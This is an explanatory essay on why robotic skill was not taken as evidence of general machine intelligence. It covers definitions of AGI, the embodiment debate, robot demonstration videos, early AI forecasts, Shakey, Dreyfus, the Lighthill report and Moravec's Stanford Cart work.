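# Robotic skill and general machine intelligence: why the first was not taken as a sign of the second

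## What robotic skill and general intelligence mean

Robotic skill is a machine's ability to perform a particular physical task reliably under stated conditions. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. When robots that could walk, dance and clean floors appeared around 2000, several leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) denied that these machines brought general intelligence any closer.

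The definition of general intelligence emphasizes learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. He argues that developers can "buy" skill, using unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge to bring a system to almost any level at a chosen task. That level is then a poor guide to how the system would do at a different task. A system built or trained for one task, or for a small family of tasks, is called narrow AI. Combining narrow systems does not obviously produce general intelligence. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made of the best narrow programs of its day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and unable to reliably apply what it learned in one field to another.

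Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, but definitions differ on whether it must include physical ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities. They leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators or sensors. *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of "Physical AGI", which must act reliably in the physical world and solve unfamiliar problems there about as well as a capable person. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a well-known scheme by Morris and colleagues treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality but doesn't require it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition restricted to "cognitive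 tasks" is not general at all, since it seems to exclude abilities such as locomotion.

Whether AGI must include physical skills is partly a question of definition, but the answer affects forecasts. A "timeline", as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains, is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Two people who agree about what existing machines can do may still give timelines many years apart if only one of them requires AGI to do physical work such as plumbing.

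### Three claims about robots and intelligence

People who connect robots with general intelligence may be making any of three claims, and the literature often runs them together.

The sufficiency claim is that a machine with enough robotic skill has general intelligence. The "coffee test", which comes close to this claim, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the coffee machine, the coffee and the right buttons, and make a cup. MIRI qualifies the proposal with "perhaps" when reporting it. Chollet classes the same feat as flexibility within one broad domain, household tasks, which is still short of generality.

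The necessity claim is that a machine cannot have general intelligence without a body and physical skill. The usual term is embodiment, which *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) explains as having a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. A person who loses all movement in an accident keeps general intelligence, so the claim has to be about how intelligence arises, not whether its owner can move at a given moment. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts the claim forward as a hypothesis, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak support on its own, since those agents are also all made of cells and the same reasoning would make cells necessary too. But the paper adds that complex behaviour in animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is on a continuum with complex human behaviour. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026)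 seems to strike the right balance in holding that there is good evidence that bodily experience shapes human concepts, but that this evidence doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body.

The route claim is that building ever more skilled robots is the best way to reach general intelligence. It is advice about research, and it could be good advice even if the sufficiency and necessity claims were both false.

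Published work already distinguishes the claim that intelligence requires a body from the claim that a body is sufficient for it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* holds that embodiment is necessary but not necessarily sufficient. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) hold that a body, physical or simulated, is sufficient but not strictly necessary. They consider grounding necessary, meaning a mechanism that gives symbols a meaning consistent with the outside world, and a body is one way to get it. Their claim of sufficiency concerns what having a body can supply, so it does not support the idea that a robot that dances well enough must be able to think.

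The claim that building robots is a good route to general intelligence is also separate from claims about whether a body is necessary or sufficient for it. Someone might accept the coffee test as proof of general intelligence and still advise against working on robots, because motors break and a program can make a million attempts overnight. Someone else might believe that a body is indispensable but plan to add it last. A third researcher might think a body is neither necessary nor sufficient and still build robots, because the physical world exposes mistakes that a simulation's designer can overlook.

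Each claim also requires different evidence. A single highly skilled machine that can do nothing else would refute the sufficiency claim, at least for that level of skill, and a single bodiless machine with general intelligence would refute the necessity claim. No single machine could settle the route claim, which requires comparing whole research programmes.

A weaker claim than sufficiency is that skill might be a sign of general intelligence without being proof of it, and much of the argument is about this claim. The strength of the sign depends on the probability that a generally intelligent robot would succeed at the task divided by the probability that a narrow one would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general robot succeeds 99 times in 100 and the narrow one 95. The ratio is 1.04, so a success is very weak evidence of general intelligence. If the conditions are so varied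 that the general robot succeeds 90 times in 100 and the narrow one 5, the ratio is 18, and a success is much stronger evidence because a narrow robot would rarely achieve it.

### Four ways to pour a cup of juice

Suppose a video shows a robot arm that lifts a bottle of juice, pours some into a plastic cup, stops before the cup overflows and sets the bottle down. At least four arrangements could produce this behavior.

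The arm may be repeating a fixed sequence of movements. Kawasaki Robotics calls this "teaching and playback". An engineer takes the arm through the motion once, and the controller stores it and replays it. The simplest version uses no sensors, so if someone moves the cup ten centimetres, the arm makes the same precise movements and pours the juice onto the table.

Alternatively, a person outside the frame may be steering the arm, which is called teleoperation. The judgement shown is then the operator's. A person may also take over only when the machine gets stuck. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Brooks describes this arrangement in driverless cars.

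A third possibility is a set of programmed reactions to sensors. A camera locates the cup, a program works out how far to tilt the bottle, and the robot tilts it back when a scale under the cup reads 200 grams. *The Sound of Simulation* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a rule of this type to generate pours in a simulator, computing the tilt angle from the starting level in the container and the share to pour out (a quarter, a half, three quarters or all). Such a robot can handle a cup in a new place because a programmer planned for that, but it will pour onto the base of an upside-down cup if nobody planned for one.

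Finally, the robot may have learned the task, which means that a training procedure adjusted a neural network until its outputs matched examples of good pouring. The examples are often teleoperated themselves, as in the experiments of *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), so the motion still derives from a person's even though no one is operating the robot. Wang and colleagues used no human demonstrations on the robot. They trained their network on the simulated pours, adding artificial sound because the pitch rises as a cup fills, and then tested it on a real arm. Over twelve pours of juice from a plastic bottle into a plastic cup, the amount missed the target by 38% on average with sound and by 46% without. Twelve scattered results are too few to establish much about juice, but sound reduced the average error in all eight combinations of liquid and container that they tried.

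Someone watching the video would probably have called most of those pours successful, since juice went into a cup. This is why the definition of robotic skill includes the words "under stated conditions". *FlowVLA* (2026), another study of pouring, sets its conditions beforehand. The robot must begin to return the container within 50 seconds of the grasp and the start of the flow, must not spill excessively or tip anything over, and fails if a human overrides it. For full success, the final weight must also be within 10% of the target. In *RL-100* (2025), where a robot hand pours nuts and snacks onto a plate, pieces that happen to bounce out do not count against it. Both rules are reasonable, but the same success rate means something different under each.

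Viewers cannot reliably tell the four arrangements apart from a video, because all of them can produce the same visible motion. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, tested this in an experiment with 9,341 participants in six countries. Without any added information, participants judged correctly whether a video contained teleoperation 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right about 64.7% of the teleoperated videos and 44.6% of the others, so they tended to suspect an operator whether or not there was one. Given three options for the range of tasks the robot could do, they picked the correct one only 27.9% of the time. Hype cannot explain all of these errors, because 35.0% of the answers credited the robot with too much, but more than a third were wrong in some other way. All the genuine footage came from the institute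 where Nakajima worked, so the right answers were known, but other companies' videos might be easier or harder to judge.

Even a truthful caption, "no teleoperation", would leave three arrangements standing. And a viewer sees the take that somebody chose to publish.

### What an observer would have to change

An observer in the room, unlike a viewer, can interfere with the robot's task. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change to a robot's task, sorted by whether they alter what the robot sees, what instruction it receives, or what movement the task requires. A short version for the juice task, with an accident added, might run as follows.

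| What the observer changes | Example | What repeated success would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cup | Ten centimetres to the left | A fixed sequence of movements |
| Shape of the cup | A narrow glass, a wide mug, a soft paper cup | Movements fitted to one container |
| Light and room | A dim lamp, a patterned cloth, a higher counter | Dependence on one laboratory |
| Bottle and contents | An opaque carton, nearly empty | A tilt angle computed for one known filling |
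| Instruction | "Half a glass", or "something to drink, but nothing fizzy" | One routine that any command sets off |
| An accident | The cup falls over and juice spreads | A routine that runs to its end regardless |

A robot teleoperated by a hidden person would pass the test in every row, so the observer also has to find out who or what is sending the commands.

Doing well in one row does not imply doing well in another. When Gao and colleagues compared several learned controllers, those that coped well with one purely visual change tended to cope with others (an average correlation of 0.84), but the average correlation across different categories of change was only 0.02. They tested few controllers, so we can have little confidence in the exact figures, but it is reasonable to think that a robot unaffected by a new tablecloth may still fail when someone rephrases the request.

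The accident differs from the rest because Gao and colleagues built their list around single changes to a given task, whereas a spill in effect sets a new task. The robot has to stop pouring, right the cup and fetch a cloth before the juice reaches the edge of the table. People manage this with common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations that they rely on without stating them. One example in *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) is that a cup with a small hole in the bottom will leak but a cup with a dent will not. Davis wrote down enough such knowledge in formal logic to prove, from a rough description of a pitcher and a pail, that tilting the pitcher moves liquid into the pail. At least in machines, knowledge about pouring and skill at pouring can each exist without the other, since the theory cannot physically pour anything and an arm that replays a fixed sequence pours very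 well without containing anything like the theory.

A robot that passed every row of the table would have shown general ability at pouring, and perhaps at kitchen work. That is much more than the video showed, but general intelligence would also require success at tasks that have little in common with pouring. If the observer publishes the table in advance, developers can train the robot for each row, which again produces skill rather than general ability. Chollet therefore calls for testing in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before, a principle that also guides some formal tests of general intelligence.

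### Why one performance means more in a person

A host who sees a guest pour juice neatly assumes, without testing, that the guest could also wipe the table, answer the door and learn a card game. Making the same assumption about machines is the error that Brooks (2015) named in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*.

Chollet's explanation uses chess. No one is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. A chess program doesn't necessarily get its skill that way. Much of the general intelligence involved may have belonged to the people who wrote it.

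Pouring juice, though, is more like riding a bicycle than playing chess. Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that we do not call an individual intelligent for learning to walk or cycle, because nearly every member of the species can do it. The host therefore learns almost nothing about the guest's cleverness from the juice. The host is confident about the door and the card game because of long experience with human beings, in whom these abilities normally develop together. The same confidence is not justified with robots, because an engineer can build a robot that pours juice and does nothing else.

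Defenders of AI have a standing complaint about this kind of reasoning. The historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, observed that each time a computer managed something new, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet's rule can seem open to the same complaint, because under it no single task, however hard, demonstrates intelligence, but it does specify in advance what would count, namely learning new tasks efficiently across a broad range, with the amount of practice and built-in knowledge on record. Under that rule, even pouring one cup of juice could be informative. If a robot that had never handled a liquid watched a person pour once and then filled a cup from a teapot, an observer who knew its training history would learn something about its ability to learn. Without that history, a video of the robot would show only that it had filled a cup.

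## 1956 to 1973: the first forecasts and the first robots that planned

The first forecasts of general machine intelligence had very little to do with robots. In the 1950s hardly any computer could sense or move anything, and forecasters reasoned from programs that proved theorems and played games poorly.

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The four organisers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten researchers might make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in two months. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the plan wildly inaccurate but think it would have looked like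 the most reliable estimate available. The organisers had often turned hard problems into simple models that worked, and computers already did mathematics that had once required highly skilled people. Nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for expecting ordinary English to be so much harder. The one visible weakness was the hardware. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, held 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that thinking did not need most of the brain's processing.

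### What the forecasters wrote

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early forecasts to their original texts. Most of the table below is based on that work.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | A machine passes for a person in typed conversation 30% of the time | 2000 |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer is chess champion, proves an important new theorem and writes music that critics value | 1967 |
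| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" (Minsky died in 2016) |
| 1962 | Good | A machine designs better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
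| 1967 | Minsky | "Few compartments of intellect" remain beyond machines | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | The machine of the 1965 forecast | 1984 to 2004 |

Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, delivered the 1957 forecasts at a banquet in Pittsburgh. He wrote the text with Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. A fourth, less often quoted prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements", a wording vague enough to make the prediction hard to disprove. Their largest claim was that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds, but they dated this only to "a visible future". They also warned that successful examples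 were still very few. The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Simon's line about "any work that a man can do", which writers usually quote from a 1965 reprint, comes from a discussion of jobs. In the same passage he wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that needs "flexible manipulation" of the rougher parts of the environment. His examples included some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, and some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level machines. That reading may be a little generous to Simon. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast, its owner gains most by putting it on the accounts, so people dig even though the machine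 is better at both. A forecast that people will keep a comparative advantage in some work therefore doesn't limit what machines will be able to do. The passage does show that Simon, well before Moravec's paradox had a name, expected physical jobs in untidy surroundings to be among the last that machines took over.

Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in stating his uncertainty. In 1959 he estimated that machine intelligence would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it arrived within a century. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts, because the ancestors of a human baby took billions of years to evolve and the human form only about a million. A machine equivalent to a human baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to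 a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He guessed the price at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His forecast in 1962 was 1978, but by 1970 it was about 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

These men were bolder than many of their colleagues. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was still possible, although he doubted it, that the IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would take a different type of computer, in which groups of components shared each function. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early publications on AI contain no timeline,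 as Muehlhauser points out, so the forecasts still quoted may come disproportionately from the optimists.

### Why chess and proofs seemed to matter so much

Simon and Newell's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. It found proofs of theorems, which is much harder than checking them. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked an action that would reduce the difference and, if something prevented that action, made removing the obstacle a new goal. Nothing in the method is specific to logic. According to the chapter on Allen Newell in *This Could Be Important*, the two programs seemed to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle that reasoning is the glory of human intelligence.

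Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1983 that the first generation of AI researchers believed a few great principles governed all intelligent behaviour. These researchers thought chess was as good a place as any to isolate the principles, which would then transfer to everything else. Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play chess badly.

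The limits of early equipment also favoured research on chess. Brooks, a roboticist, recalls in his essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that in the early 1960s anyone who wanted a picture in a computer had to print a photograph, fix it to a rotating drum and pass it in front of a single light sensor. Exchanging chess moves with a computer required only a keyboard and a printer. In 1948 Turing had reasoned that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough, and that games and cryptography were better places to begin. Starting there was sensible, but it made it easy to mistake the problems that were convenient to study for those central to intelligence.

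Simon and Newell also claimed to have the beginnings of a theory for "ill-structured" problems, but they used the term for several different things. A problem could be ill-structured because nobody had a workable procedure for solving it, or because its goal was vague, as when someone has to judge the quality of an educational system. Theorem proving is hard only in the first way, since the rules are complete and a finished proof is easy to check. Success at it showed real progress in searching through large numbers of possibilities, but gave little evidence of progress on situations in which someone must first work out what the problem is. A robot in an ordinary room faces both difficulties, because it has to find out what is in the room before it can reason about it.

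### How Shakey worked

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on that problem from 1966 to 1972 with Shakey, the first mobile robot to plan its actions from a model of its surroundings. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range-finder on a movable head and wire "whiskers" that detected collisions. A separate computer controlled it by radio. Shakey had no arm, so it could move objects only by pushing them.

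*A Mobile Automaton* (Nilsson, 1969) describes a version of the robot in which an operator could type in a destination. The camera then took a picture of 120 by 120 points in 16 shades of grey. A program marked the points where the brightness changed sharply, looked for short line segments among them, threw away isolated segments and joined the rest into long straight lines. Another program traced where the floor met a wall or an object. The programmers knew the camera's height and angle, so the software could convert the clear floor in the picture into an area on a map.

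The map was a grid, and the software divided any partly occupied square into smaller ones, down to about a foot across. A search program found the shortest route past the corners of the obstacles, and the robot turned and rolled along it one straight section at a time. Each step of the motors moved it 1/32 of an inch. The robot took no more pictures on the way unless it hit something.

Tasks such as "push the three objects together" needed a plan. The 1969 version treated planning as the proof of a theorem, namely that there is some place *p* and some situation *s* in which all three objects are at *p*:

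∃*p* ∃*s* [Position(OB1, *p*, *s*) ∧ Position(OB2, *p*, *s*) ∧ Position(OB3, *p*, *s*)]

The software also contained axioms about actions, for example that an object pushed to a place is then at that place. To prove the theorem, it had to construct a suitable situation, and the steps of that construction were the plan, which was to push the second object, then the third, to where the first one stood.

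This was elegant, but it ran into the frame problem. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) gives the example of a robot that must cross a room to shut an open window. Once the robot has moved, the world is in a new situation, and the program cannot deduce that the window is still open unless an axiom states that moving does not close windows. Every action needs such an axiom for every kind of fact it does not change. With ten actions and a hundred kinds of fact, the program could need close to a thousand of these axioms.

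SRI's second version, completed in 1971, used a planner called STRIPS to avoid most of this. Each action had a list of conditions that had to hold beforehand, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. To go through a door, for instance, the robot had to be next to it and the door had to be clear. The planner then deleted the robot's old location and added the new room. Any basic fact not on the delete list stayed as it was. STRIPS chose among actions by means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver, and used theorem proving only to check what was true in a given state. It could also replace the particular rooms and boxes in a finished plan with variables and store the result for later use.

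The larger change was in how Shakey carried out a plan. The first version never checked its progress, and Raphael reports that even a correct long plan had virtually no chance of success, because the slightest error anywhere ruined the rest. In the second version, a program called PLANEX checked the result of each action before starting the next. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the design of an experiment to test this. The operator would tell Shakey to block a certain doorway with a certain box, and the experimenters would then put an unexpected box in the robot's way. The team expected the camera to detect the obstacle, the software to add it to the model, and PLANEX to adapt the stored plan to a route through a different room. The text gives only these expected results and does not record a trial.

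All of this depended on careful preparation of the rooms. The objects were plain boxes and wedges, painted red, grey or white. The team had given up black paint because it reflected too little light for the range-finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings, kept the lighting even to remove shadows, and ran a dark strip along the foot of the walls so the camera could find the edge of the floor. Only Shakey moved. Even so, the model for the door-blocking experiment began with 170 axioms for seven rooms, which was very large for the time.

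Shakey was also slow. Moravec writes in *Shakey the robot* (1998) that on a very good day it could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours. In Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues' *Shakey* (2017), Feigenbaum doubts that it travelled as much as one kilometre in total.

Shakey had very little robotic skill, by design. Its builders wrote in 1966 that limbs and delicate grasping were irrelevant to the project, because even a very simple vehicle raised hard problems for AI. Raphael remarked that industry's programmed manipulators, by contrast, had considerable strength and dexterity but almost no ability to perceive or solve problems. So by 1972 engineers could already see from these machines that skilled movement and flexible planning were separate achievements.

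### The *Life* article and the survey

Most Americans who heard of Shakey probably did so from *Life* magazine, which published Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person" on 20 November 1970. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky said it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would teach itself, reaching genius level within months, and soon afterwards its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and commonly asked to be given 15 years.

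Minsky denied having said it. Histories by McCorduck and by Daniel Crevier both report that he protested in writing as soon as the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He recalled agreeing at the time with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that joke before 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered his earlier view.

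The rest of the article gives reason to doubt the quotation. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, gathering rocks and laying bridges over crevices, but according to Crevier, the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach also described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything.

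It seems best to leave "three to eight years" out of any record of Minsky's forecasts. That doesn't improve his record much, since nobody disputes that he said in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

A better guide to opinion in the field is a 1972 survey, published the following year by Donald Michie of Edinburgh University. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (figures are rounded). The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. Even if the people Darrach met often said 15 years, that was not typical of the field two years later. Respondents were apparently not asked how confident they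 were, so the results don't separate firm predictions from guesses.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole project of AI in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Part of his argument was that in one area of AI after another, early success had led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way.

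The other part was about how people think. Dreyfus argued that a good chess player notices that one area of the board is interesting before counting out moves, whereas a program has to count from the beginning. A listener takes the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence from the situation without listing the alternatives. People also pick out what is essential in a problem before they try any steps, and recognise a pattern without running through a list of features. If these abilities do not consist of applying rules to separate facts, writing more rules will not reproduce them. In a 1967 paper he added that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, an early form of the necessity claim.

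Dreyfus compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. This kind of mistake became known as the first-step fallacy. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, defined it as the belief that once a simple system works, researchers are already on their way to a useful machine with real intelligence. According to the article, the usual problem at the next step was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot has ten possible actions at each moment, there are 100,000 possible plans of five steps, which a computer can search, but ten billion plans of ten steps. A method that works well in a prepared room may therefore be useless in a slightly larger one, and the demonstration in the prepared room would not show this.

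Methods developed for simple systems do sometimes prove useful elsewhere. Shakey's route-finding method, now called A*, is the basis of most route-finding in digital maps, and many later planners describe actions in the style of STRIPS. But it is a mistake to take a demonstration as evidence that a method will extend without asking how the computation it needs and the errors it makes grow as the surroundings become less tidy. SRI's own vision researchers did consider this. They wrote that their main result was perhaps an appreciation of how complex real scenes are, and that their first step towards a general capability was "very small indeed".

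The field mostly ignored Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT answered him in a 1968 memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", and in 1967 a chess program from the same laboratory beat him, which delighted his opponents. Dreyfus had observed in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. The game showed that this was no longer true, but it did not refute his explanation of how people play. Shannon had already given a more serious reply in 1961. He argued that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate whatever it does, provided someone can describe the brain's operation exactly. Nobody could. Shannon's argument refutes the claim that digital computers can never be intelligent, but it does not answer Dreyfus's criticism of the programs of the 1960s.

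Later judgements are divided in the same way. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 paper unconvincing, but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the few replies from AI researchers often misrepresented it. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with seeing the importance of ambiguity, context and unconscious processing, but fault him for suggesting that computers might be near their limit and that progress would need "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since surpassed every human at chess and can translate most passages intelligibly.

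A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the analysis by Armstrong and colleagues, gave Dreyfus less credit, objecting that he answered "never" to everything and that a forecaster with only one answer is bound to be right for a while. This is a fair criticism of him as a forecaster, but a weaker one of his 1965 paper, which gave specific reasons why specific methods would fail, and those reasons could have turned out to be wrong.

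### The Lighthill report

The best-known official criticism came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid dynamics. Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's view of AI, and his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, appeared in 1973. Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for specific practical jobs such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. Category B was work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. The B stood for both "building robots" and "bridge".

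Lighthill expected automation and brain research to prosper, each within an established science where its results could be judged. He thought robot building was justified only if it linked the two, and that it had failed to do so. He argued that a general program with little knowledge of its subject has to search for solutions, and that the combinatorial explosion makes this search unworkable on any problem of realistic size. People can avoid the explosion by giving a program detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, but he counted such special-purpose programs as automation. Robots that stacked blocks on a table did not impress him, because the table top was a small artificial world and he saw no reason to expect the methods to work outside it.

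McCarthy replied in a review that Lighthill's three categories left out the actual subject of AI, which he saw as the study of problem solving in its own right, apart from any application and from how brains do it. On this view, AI did not need to be a bridge between other sciences. He also objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, before Lighthill raised it, and that much of their work consisted of ways to reduce it. But he conceded that the field had faults, including what he called the "Look, ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes the result without identifying any mechanism that others could study.

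Michie had more at stake, because his department at Edinburgh built robots. He, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill on television at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Michie defended robots as experimental equipment, arguing that a machine that has to see, plan and act exposes problems that researchers miss when they study each ability separately. SRI had found this with Shakey, whose first version failed at monitoring its plans, a problem that nobody had studied because it belonged to no single speciality. Edinburgh's robot Freddy could pick parts out of a jumbled heap and assemble a toy car, a harder task than stacking blocks, but it was still far from a general-purpose robot.

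Lighthill's dilemma described the programs of 1973 well, though it assumed that people would have to put in the knowledge by hand. A program that learned most of what it needed could in principle be both broad and capable, but neither Michie nor anyone else had one to show him.

In a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe the report as the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities. In the United States, the money for Shakey had already run out in 1972 because the Defense Department's research agency was moving its support from robots to speech understanding and to programs that stored the knowledge of human experts. SRI's researchers moved to those areas too.

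## 1973 to 1999: why movement and perception proved harder than reasoning

While SRI's researchers were leaving robotics, Hans Moravec, a graduate student at nearby Stanford University, was trying to get a computer to drive a cart across a room. He worked on this from 1973 to 1979. The experience led to Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks that are hard for people were easier to automate than a small child's perception and movement.

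### The Stanford Cart

According to *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), engineers at Stanford built the Cart in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how someone on Earth could steer a vehicle on the Moon. Moravec wrote a program to steer it without a person. The Cart's only sensor was a television camera, which slid along a track before each move and took nine pictures. The program picked out small patches of high contrast, found them in all nine pictures and calculated the distance to each from how far it shifted between pictures, since near objects shift more than distant ones. It then planned a path around the obstacles and moved the Cart forward about a metre. After the next set of pictures, it used the apparent movement of the patches to estimate how far the Cart had actually gone.

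Each metre took 10 to 15 minutes of computing, so the Cart covered three to five metres an hour. A course with two or three obstacles was at least 15 metres long, and the battery lasted five hours at most. Moravec could make full runs only when hardly anyone else was using the mainframe, between two and six o'clock on some nights and on some weekend mornings.

In the last week before the laboratory moved, Moravec recorded three runs of about 20 metres. On one indoor course the Cart steered around a chair, a large cardboard icosahedron and a cardboard tree. On a harder one it was lining itself up with a narrow gap when the battery ran low. Outdoors, the program kept underestimating how far the Cart had moved, so it put the same obstacles on its map twice, in different places, until a clear path appeared blocked. Moravec restarted the program, and the Cart drove into an icosahedron that had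 been four metres in front of it. Shadows also caused errors, because the program often used their sharp edges as landmarks, and these moved by up to half a metre between sets of pictures.

The program always detected chairs in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard shapes about half the time because their surfaces had too little detail. Moravec found this ironic because Shakey's rooms contained only plain shapes. He thought Shakey's edge-finding method would work poorly in ordinary, textured surroundings. Each robot's success was therefore poor evidence of how it would do in the other's environment.

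Moravec traced the errors in the Cart's estimated position to a bug he called trivial in retrospect. When he ran a corrected program on the pictures from the outdoor run, almost all of these errors disappeared, though he had no room to test it on the Cart itself. The slowness was harder to fix. In 1984 his new robot Neptune took just under an hour to cross a room. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) estimated that an outdoor vehicle travelling at a few kilometres an hour would need about 100 times the processing speed of his laboratory's mainframes.

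### The observation and its explanation

Moravec stated the paradox in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility.

Moravec also recalled the mid-1960s, when researchers began connecting computers to cameras and mechanical arms. These computers were more powerful than the ones that had run the early chess, geometry and calculus programs, and their programs were larger, but they could only sometimes find and grasp a bright block on a dark table. Seeing was harder partly because of the input. A chess position is little more than a list of which piece stands on each of 64 squares. A good picture is about a million numbers, each giving the shade or colour of one point, and none of them indicates where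 a teacup ends and the table begins.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have perceived and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain regions for both. We use these regions without effort or awareness, so perceiving and moving seem simple. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. It seems hard because we do it slowly and badly, and a machine might need much less computation to match us. Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power and used the result to predict when machines would reach human level.

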